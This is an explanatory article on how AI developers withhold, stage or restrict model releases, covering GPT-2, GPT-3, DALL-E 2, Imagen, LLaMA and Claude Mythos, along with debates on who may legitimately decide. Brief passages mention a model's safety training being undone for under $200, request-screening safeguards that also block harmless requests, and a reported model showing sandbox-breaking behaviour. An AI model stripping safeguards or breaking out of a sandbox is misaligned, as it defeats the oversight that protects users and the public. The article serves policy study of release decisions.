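# Private decisions to withhold or stage the release of AI capabilities

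## What does it mean to withhold a model, and why would that need justifying?

AI companies usually sell or publish the models they build. Since 2019, some have withheld a finished model, delayed its release or restricted who may use it because they judged that it could do serious harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse such as fake news and spam. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing*. The model found and exploited software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations it chose.

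In both cases the developer made the choice itself, although Anthropic was by then discussing its model with US officials. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no agreed standard for responsible release and no body with the job of writing one. People therefore dispute who has the right to decide which capabilities are released to the public and who may use them first.

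### The file and the service

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and can also train it further on their own material, which changes how it behaves. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the file for anyone to download. The developer can instead keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, either through a web page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send requests and get answers. The developer can then monitor what users ask for and cut off their access.

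Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases an approach to safe deployment on this difference. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis can turn away customers who want the model for that purpose, without having to remove medical content from the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building a copy.

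A developer who releases a model's weights gives up control over how others modify it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service, but a developer who hosts the model can notice this and stop it.

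### The options, and what a developer can take back

Solaiman arranges releases along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on a web page, open through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Developers also choose whether to admit everyone or only people they approve. The scheme describes systems announced between 2018 and 2022, and developers have since combined the levels in new ways. The options differ most in how much the developer can undo after release.

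A developer that fully withholds a model can still release it later in almost any form. Google described its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, without letting outsiders use them. In the most extreme case, outsiders do not know that the model exists. Once a developer has described a model, however, it cannot take the description back. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI conceded that secrecy could no longer protect GPT-2, because motivated groups could reproduce the unreleased part from what the company had already published.

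A delay postpones the choice among the other options. The developer can change its mind until the release date. After that, whether it can reverse the decision depends on whether it published the model as a file or offered it as a service.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions over nine months, from 124 million weights up to 1.5 billion. A developer that stages a release can stop if one step goes badly, but it cannot recall the files that other people have already downloaded. Shevlane also considers size an imprecise control, since a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and for that reason classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access. A leak can also end the staging early. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights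 later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

A developer that offers a model only through an API can later change the rules for its use, cap the number of requests, block a customer or switch the model off. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in this way, and Shevlane describes how it sorted uses into those it generally allowed (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts). In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and later restored it. However, a developer cannot retrieve the answers users have already collected, which may be enough to train an imitation of the model, a practice known as distillation.

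Vetted access adds a check on the user. How much the developer can later undo depends on what it gave the approved user. If the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw the login. Solaiman warns that approved downloads leak much more easily, because researchers share files and passwords within their own circles, though requiring approval still creates some barrier. OpenAI used both methods with the research partners who studied the larger versions of GPT-2. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model, some worked through a secure interface, and some did both. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview hosted, so it can cut a partner off, but the partner will still know about any flaw it has found.

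A newer arrangement pairs a public model with a less restricted version for vetted users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model. In Fable, the public version, separate AI systems screen each request and send anything they flag as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempted distillation to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and admitted that the screening also caught harmless requests. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first users of Mythos. The developer can tighten or loosen the screening at any time without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had cut the number of blocks by about 55% between one version of Fable and the next. It also reports that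 organisations could apply for the corresponding version of Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

Developers can also withhold technical details, whether or not they release the model. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but neither the training data nor the training code. Anthropic described some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but for many that nobody had yet repaired, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. Developers can publish withheld details at any time, but they can't take back what they have published. They also can't easily control what a partial disclosure lets different users do. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce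 text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could run the complete chatbot, while those who couldn't fill the gap were unable to produce any text with it.

Under all these options, the developer can usually widen access later but can seldom restrict it again. This is an argument for caution, because people are bad at forecasting the effects of a new technology. But waiting also harms the people whom the model would have helped in the meantime, and a later release does not give them back the lost time.

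### Danger, profit and law

Almost all of these restrictions would also make sense for a company with no interest in safety. A firm that keeps its weights on its own servers can charge for each request and deny competitors a copy. Shevlane attributes the GPT-3 API to both commercial motives and a fear of mass-produced disinformation. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold training code because of competition, intellectual property or misuse, and training data because of property rights, privacy or a lack of consent from the people it concerns.

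The form of a release reveals little about the developer's motives. Anthropic brought Fable 5 to subscribers in stages and said this was because it was short of computing capacity. It also screened for distillation, citing the risk that imitations could spread without safeguards, but the same screening protects its product from rivals.

Outsiders struggle to tell which motive led a developer to restrict a model, because the evidence of danger consists largely of tests on a model they cannot run. To check that evidence, a sceptic has to ask the developer for the very access in dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained in February 2019 about the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two other outside groups tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and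 Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests can confirm that a danger exists, but not that it was the reason for the restriction. Nor does a commercial motive prove the safety reason false, since a restriction can be both profitable and necessary.

### Being right and having the right

A company's decision to withhold a powerful model affects people who have never dealt with the company. That makes it harder to treat like an ordinary refusal to sell something, for which a company owes nobody an explanation. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so whoever controls access to it also influences whose software gets repaired first. Solaiman also worries about power, because only a few organisations have the data and computers to build such systems, and closed release leaves them to shape the technology among themselves.

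A developer that publishes a model's weights also decides alone, on behalf of everyone, and it cannot reverse the decision. Shevlane explains what the public gains using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. People who download the model are free to use it as they like, but they gain no power over how anyone else uses it and no say in what the community as a whole should allow.

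Philosophers discuss the right to make such decisions as a question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. They also distinguish legitimacy from justice, because people disagree so deeply about what justice requires that useful institutions could never get enough support if only fully just ones deserved it. A legitimate institution gives people a reason to follow a rule whether or not they think it is good, just as club members may have reason to follow a rule they find pointless because they agreed to the club's rules when they joined.

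A developer is not quite a ruler in this sense, because it sets terms for its own users and shuts everybody else out but does not issue rules to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* reports that recent writers find it too narrow to ask about legitimacy only within states, but they extend the question to international affairs, and applying it to a private company goes a step further. For release decisions, legitimacy can mean the right to make a decision that binds or affects others, as distinct from making it well. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that the kind of power platforms and AI systems exercise over people's dealings with one another needs justified ends, legitimate procedures and holders with the authority to use it. Lazar is not writing about the release of models, but if the same criteria apply there, a developer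 with an excellent end could still fail on procedure or authority.

Arguments about withheld models tend to merge three questions: whether the decision was right, whether the developer had the right to make it, and whether people accept it. Evidence about how much misuse followed a release bears on the first question but has little bearing on the second. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it did not know whether holding GPT-2 back was the right decision. EFF also left that question open, but criticised how the company had handled the decision.

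Acceptance is the easiest of the three to misread. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Organisations that need the model have every reason to court whoever controls it, so their lobbying does not show that they recognise the company's authority. Buchanan and Keohane insist that the right to rule does not reduce to the self-interest of those who comply.

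### Refusing everyone and choosing a few

Lobbying of that kind makes sense only when a developer is choosing among applicants. A developer that refuses everyone keeps an advantage for itself but gives no outsider an advantage over another. A developer that admits only some applicants becomes a gatekeeper, because those it admits gain an advantage over the rest. For example, a bank with access can test its systems with the new model while a competitor without access cannot.

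There is a serious case for giving some parties access before others. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat release as a game in which a laboratory moves first, then a defender and an attacker race to fix or exploit the same software flaws. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working attack. If both sides get the new model, the attacker keeps this advantage, and if neither does, the same contest continues with the older model. Giving only the defender early access creates a gap between the two sides, and in their analysis this gap protects people more than the general level of capability does. They conclude that for dual-use capabilities, which serve both attack and defence, the order of access matters more than the decision whether to deploy.

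Their game has one defender, but a real developer faces thousands of hospitals, banks, utilities and volunteer programmers, and has to decide which of them count as defenders. Those left out benefit if the chosen ones repair software that everybody shares; otherwise they have to wait. The choice may also compromise the people who are supposed to check the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Bommasani and colleagues, points out that auditors with early access may appear to risk losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users.

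Toh and Jain treat how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability as separate questions, and want an independent body to set the terms of access. They object that developers who assign access under their own frameworks act quickly but without independent verification. Anthropic has shown some sympathy for this idea. In April 2026 it wrote that an independent organisation of companies and the public sector might be the best home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. In October it opened an expanded verification programme of its own, with three tiers of access for security professionals.

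## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what did nine months of staging show?

OpenAI explained each step of the GPT-2 release in public and worked with outside researchers between the steps. Its account shows fairly clearly what the company feared, what it measured and how fast others caught up, but it is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

### The model and the worries about it

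OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages linked in well-rated Reddit posts. The largest version was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI reported that this version beat earlier systems on several language tests without training on material from those tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%.

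Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 continued in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. But users needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of the samples were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it occasionally described impossible events such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried mainly that GPT-2 could be used to produce large volumes of passable text at almost no cost. On 14 February 2019 it listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or faked social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It had also shown that further training could give closer control over what the model wrote. After training on Amazon reviews, for example, GPT-2 could write new ones with a chosen star rating.

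The company therefore published only the paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some news outlets got limited access to a demonstration.

OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its GPT-2 results, but that its release strategy would limit the number of organisations doing so at first and leave more time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says this time was for testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society get used to such systems.

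OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, they would need past examples of how to handle dangerous research (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). There were none, he said, so OpenAI would have to create one. On this view, the staged release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which makes it harder to say what would have counted as failure.

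### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable for the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. By November it was referring to its "original staged release plan", although the plan dates from May.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
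|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Large collections of output from all four sizes, a sample of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far, template for a legal agreement with research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

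Early accounts give the two smallest versions as 117 million and 345 million. OpenAI later corrected both figures, which it had miscounted.

OpenAI staged the release by size because larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherently and so would be more useful to a spammer or propagandist. In its August report, quoted by VentureBeat, the company reasoned that staggering the releases left time to analyse risks, and that lessons from the smaller models could guide its decisions about the larger ones.

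In May, OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model. It also believed that many others could already train something similar, so withholding this version would achieve little. It listed other factors but did not say how it had weighed them. These included how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size, how much work a person still had to do, how strongly people wanted the model for good purposes, and any signs of misuse.

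By August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. It had found several useful applications, which according to MIT Technology Review included tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, and work on answering medical questions. The company concluded that releasing the 774-million version would do more good than harm. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, although a partner's findings or misuse of the new version might change that. It set no threshold for either, so outsiders could not have known in advance what would stop the release.

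OpenAI gave different reasons for the last step. It said that publishing the full model would help people detect its output, and that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but went ahead with the final stage to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

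### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Four institutions studied the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University examined how readily people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still identify the model's text after the model was trained further on a particular subject. OpenAI published a non-commercial version of its legal agreement so that other organisations could share unreleased models in the same way.

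Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain led the Cornell work. In the first round, they showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the Times articles. A person generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a program that posts thousands of unread articles a day, which was closer to the danger OpenAI had described in February.

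When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that these results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 on a scale up to 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning is sound for the last step, because the full model scored only slightly higher than a version people could already download. But the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, was between two versions that were both public by August, and OpenAI did not publish the comparison until November. Judging each release only against the previous one also lets a developer take several small steps without ever asking whether it would have accepted the total increase at once.

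To test whether extremists could adapt GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers trained versions of it further on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced propaganda for each. This showed that people with the skills of a research centre could misuse the model in this way, but not that any extremist group had tried, or that machine-written propaganda would win more recruits than what such groups already wrote themselves. Detection software did poorly on individual texts from these models, but the researchers thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a text generator.

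OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Suppose one in every hundred posts on a website is machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would catch nearly all the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about 10.

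The 95% figure also came from favourable conditions, since OpenAI had trained and tested the detector on output from the same model. Accuracy depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text, and it fell when someone had trained the language model further, as a determined abuser might. Larger models' text was harder to detect, but training detectors on it made them more accurate and robust, which supported OpenAI's case for publishing the full model. OpenAI also released the detector, while accepting that abusers could use it to check whether their own text would evade detection.

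OpenAI's work on bias was more preliminary, though bias had been one of its reasons for staging the release. It tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias and published a short document on the model's known problems, but called its tests incomplete and asked for common standards. The stages were roughly three months apart. In 2023, Solaiman noted that developers have no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months and sometimes years.

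OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill and resources into people with little of either, people able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. In online forums they found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had died down by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no one sharing code or instructions for either, and no actual cases.

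Monitoring forums works best for detecting amateurs who talk in public. State-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but they were the hardest to observe. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

### How others caught up

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 (VentureBeat put the number at five). OpenAI found the conversations awkward, because they involved talking frankly about unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. By then the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights.

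Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, chose not to release a large model. The start-up AI21 Labs limited its text generator to a size that others had already made public. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size GPT-2, and it took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible.

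Before the month was out, two recent master's students at Brown University had done so. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no previous experience with language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, described how they had rebuilt what OpenAI withheld:

- For the training code, they adapted Grover's, and could reuse most of its settings.
- For the data, they followed OpenAI's published description. They collected well-rated links from an existing archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text, kept the English pages and removed near-duplicates and very short documents.
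- For the component that splits text into units the model can process, they used the one OpenAI had published with its small versions.
- Google provided the computing through a research programme. They valued it at about $50,000 in cloud prices and said that slower methods would cost much less.

The students' model had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the text collections they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. It is a reasonable check on a replication, but it does not measure how convincing readers would find the output, and OpenAI's published credibility scores cover only its own versions. The students could not establish whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had. They said they had repeatedly tried and failed to reach the original researchers for clarification.

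They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and if two beginners could do it, so could many others. The second was that large language models were the best available way to recognise text from such models, so defenders needed them. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

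Later events gave some support to the second reason. The students also published their reconstructed training data, called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) notes that it was instrumental in developing RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its own detector. OpenAI gave better detection as a reason for releasing the full GPT-2 in November, much as the students had in August. By February 2023 people were downloading OpenWebText about 1.2 million times a month. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard resource because OpenAI never released its own data.

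The replication lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others making a comparable one available, was therefore about six months. Several groups could have ended it sooner but chose not to. Solaiman and colleagues record that a student at the Technical University of Munich, for example, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing. Once the Brown students had posted their weights, however, anyone could get a copy without spending the $50,000. A developer that withholds a model of this kind can delay its spread only until the least cautious capable group decides to publish.

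### Precaution or false alarm?

OpenAI saw no misuse that it considered strong evidence of a problem. The delay may have worked by keeping the best version from abusers while defenders prepared. It is also possible that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that some misuse happened where OpenAI could not see it. The lack of strong evidence does little to help choose among these explanations.

The order of events weakens it further. Until August, OpenAI was watching what people did with versions no larger than 355 million weights. Their good behaviour with a weak model was little evidence of what they would do with a stronger one. For the full model, the only public evidence before OpenAI's own release came from the Brown replica, which was available for more than two months. If withholding the full model had been the main thing preventing abuse, some sign of it might have appeared in that time,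 but OpenAI reported none. This is only weak evidence that the danger was small, because two months is a short time, fewer people knew of the replica, and OpenAI may not have been looking for its output.

GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to attract much misuse. In November OpenAI wrote that text generators would be more likely to attract abusers once their output became more reliable and coherent. A spammer who had to discard half of the results might reasonably have kept using old methods. If so, the fear was premature, but not necessarily wrong about later models.

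Clark came to a similar view in an essay he wrote for the fifth anniversary of GPT-2, by which time he was at Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to trading on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. A developer that withholds a model too early gives up the model's benefits and loses some credibility, and people may be less willing to listen when a more dangerous model arrives. Any particular restriction also becomes less effective over time. In May 2024 Willison reported that anyone renting a suitable server could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

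OpenAI later treated the episode as excessive caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that assumption, developers could practise for that moment only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems, watch how people used them and improve the next ones.

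Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account soon after leaving the company. Nolan reports him saying that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage said that releasing the model in increments and sharing lessons at each step was an early form of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommended, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it at the time.

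Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support him on the main point. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing ordinary near-term abuses such as spam and fake news, and did not mention AGI. OpenAI's later account also has some basis, since Clark spoke in 2019 of building up examples for the day when someone creates AGI, but a person can want that practice without believing that AGI will arrive suddenly.

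Brundage worried that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, developers may come to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they hold anything back. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of the decision to withhold GPT-2, and accepted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it was a mistake. But he also warned that it would be disastrous to conclude only that OpenAI had looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was wrong.

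The staged release had clearer effects as a precedent, and some other developers copied the procedure within months. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that people would now see it as an option for future projects. OpenAI did not soon publish another language model's weights in stages. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for a new open language model, calling it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

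## How did developers restrict their models between 2020 and 2025?

OpenAI kept the weights of its next language model, GPT-3, private and controlled who could use the model and for what. Most of the well-known restrictions of the following five years worked similarly. Some of the developers below consulted governments or other outsiders, but each made its own decision and none needed permission.

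| Model | Danger the developer named | Restriction | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, June 2020) | Spam, harassment, disinformation | API access for approved customers | Waiting list dropped in November 2021; OpenAI kept the weights |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Deceptive, violent or sexual images; bias | Trusted users first, then a waiting list | Open to anyone from September 2022 |
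| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | Misuse, social stereotypes | No code or public demonstration | Limited demonstration, then a successor in Google's products |
| LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) | Misuse, not specified | Weights for approved researchers only | Leaked within days |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | Impersonation | Custom voices for a few partners | Custom voices on sale to eligible customers by 2026 |
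| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Public release with filters on those topics | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, July 2025) | "High-risk areas", not specified | Postponed for more tests | Published in August 2025 |

### GPT-3 and its waiting list

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI gave selected users access through an API and listed three reasons for not publishing the model (OpenAI, 2020). Revenue from the API would pay for the company's research, safety and policy work. Models this large were so expensive and difficult to run that publishing them would mainly help large companies, while smaller ones could afford to pay for API access. An API would also make it easier for OpenAI to respond to misuse.

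OpenAI had feared that someone would use GPT-2 to produce passable text in bulk. It could now check each customer for that risk. Before an application went live, its makers had to explain who would use it, how open-ended it was and how they would deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It considered applications safer if they capped the length of the text, kept to certain topics or had a person involved.

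The approval process also gave OpenAI influence over research on its own product. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic programme, but OpenAI started with very few of them and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Meanwhile, approved companies were already using GPT-3 commercially. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said in a press report kept in the AI Incident Database that the company had let commercial use and outside research on bias happen at the same time, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

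OpenAI gave Microsoft much broader rights than other customers. In September 2020, it agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, as part of a partnership the two companies had announced a year earlier (OpenAI, 2020). Everyone else still had to apply to use the model through the API.

OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list after 17 months for developers in supported countries. It said that progress on safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. From then on, OpenAI mainly restricted how developers used its models rather than who could use them. It still reviewed applications before they went live, and it banned adult content because it could not reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones. The safeguards may well have justified the change, but OpenAI earned money from each new customer,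 so it had reason to make the change regardless.

### The image generators of 2022

OpenAI was slower to admit paying customers to DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Michigan Public (2022) described the first users as a vetted group, mostly researchers, academics, journalists and artists. OpenAI asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that users in the preview had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 violations. This low rate was weak evidence of what the general public would do, because OpenAI had picked these users because it trusted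 them.

OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E. On 20 July 2022 it announced that it would invite a million more (*DALL·E now available in beta*). It now rejected uploaded pictures of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it had improved its filters for violent and sexual content. In the same announcement, it introduced paid credits and gave users the right to sell their images.

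Google was more cautious. It announced Imagen on 23 May, according to 9to5Google (2022), and released neither the code nor a public demonstration. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. But the project's web page, Google Research's *Imagen*, lists faults in the model. Part of its training data came from a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

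Google was worried that Imagen could cause harm through ordinary use as well as abuse. Withholding the model prevented both, but also prevented outsiders from measuring its bias. Google recognised the value of outside audits and promised to look for a way to allow them while limiting access. It said it would not release Imagen for public use without further safeguards, but did not specify what those safeguards would have to achieve.

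Stability AI restricted Stable Diffusion only briefly. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company offered the weights to researchers who obtained access and said it was working towards a public release soon. The leak that Solaiman describes therefore affected, at most, the timing of a release the company had already planned. Stability AI released the weights to everyone on 22 August, which Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw as the one crucial difference from DALL-E. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections that came with the model. The licence made users responsible for using it ethically and legally, and a filter, which users could adjust, removed unwanted images.

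Five weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) again credited better safety systems. Competition may have hastened the decision, since anyone still waiting could use Stable Diffusion instead. One reader titled a comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access* (2022) "Too late!" But OpenAI had been admitting more people since May and charging them since July, before Stable Diffusion was public, so it might have opened DALL-E that autumn anyway.

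OpenAI's risk document for DALL-E 2, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, acknowledged that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. A developer that shows off a model while restricting it may therefore lead competitors to catch up sooner.

Google later offered the public a demonstration, which Gizmodo's *Google Will Let You Experiment With Its AI Image Generator…But Barely* described as limited. Google launched a successor in December 2023, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 2*. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* lists where people could use it, including the company's chatbot, search engine and cloud service for businesses.

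### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models whose weights it tried to share only with outsiders it approved. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it would consider researchers' applications case by case and allow only noncommercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It mentioned bias, toxic comments and false statements as problems for researchers to study, but did not specify what misuse it wanted to prevent.

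Meta had made its LLaMA models small so that researchers without much computing power could study them. Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* quotes the company's paper, which reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor. The small size also made a stolen copy unusually useful, because GPT-3's weights would have been little use to most people without a data centre.

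Within days, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta asked the software site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another. The company stood by its approach, which it said balanced responsibility and openness.

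Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had produced the worst of both outcomes. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he said LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Law-abiding researchers still had to apply to Meta for access, while others could download the leaked files.

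In a letter dated 6 June (US Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that it should have expected the model to spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They asked how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, whom it had consulted, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. If he was right, a leak harmed Meta less than it would have harmed a company that made its money by selling access.

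Six weeks later, Meta (2023) published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use. It had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model, so vetting each applicant would have been a large task even if it had worked. Meta now argued that openness was safer because many outsiders could test the models and help fix their faults. It had also asked people inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2, and had used the results to train it further.

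### Voice Engine

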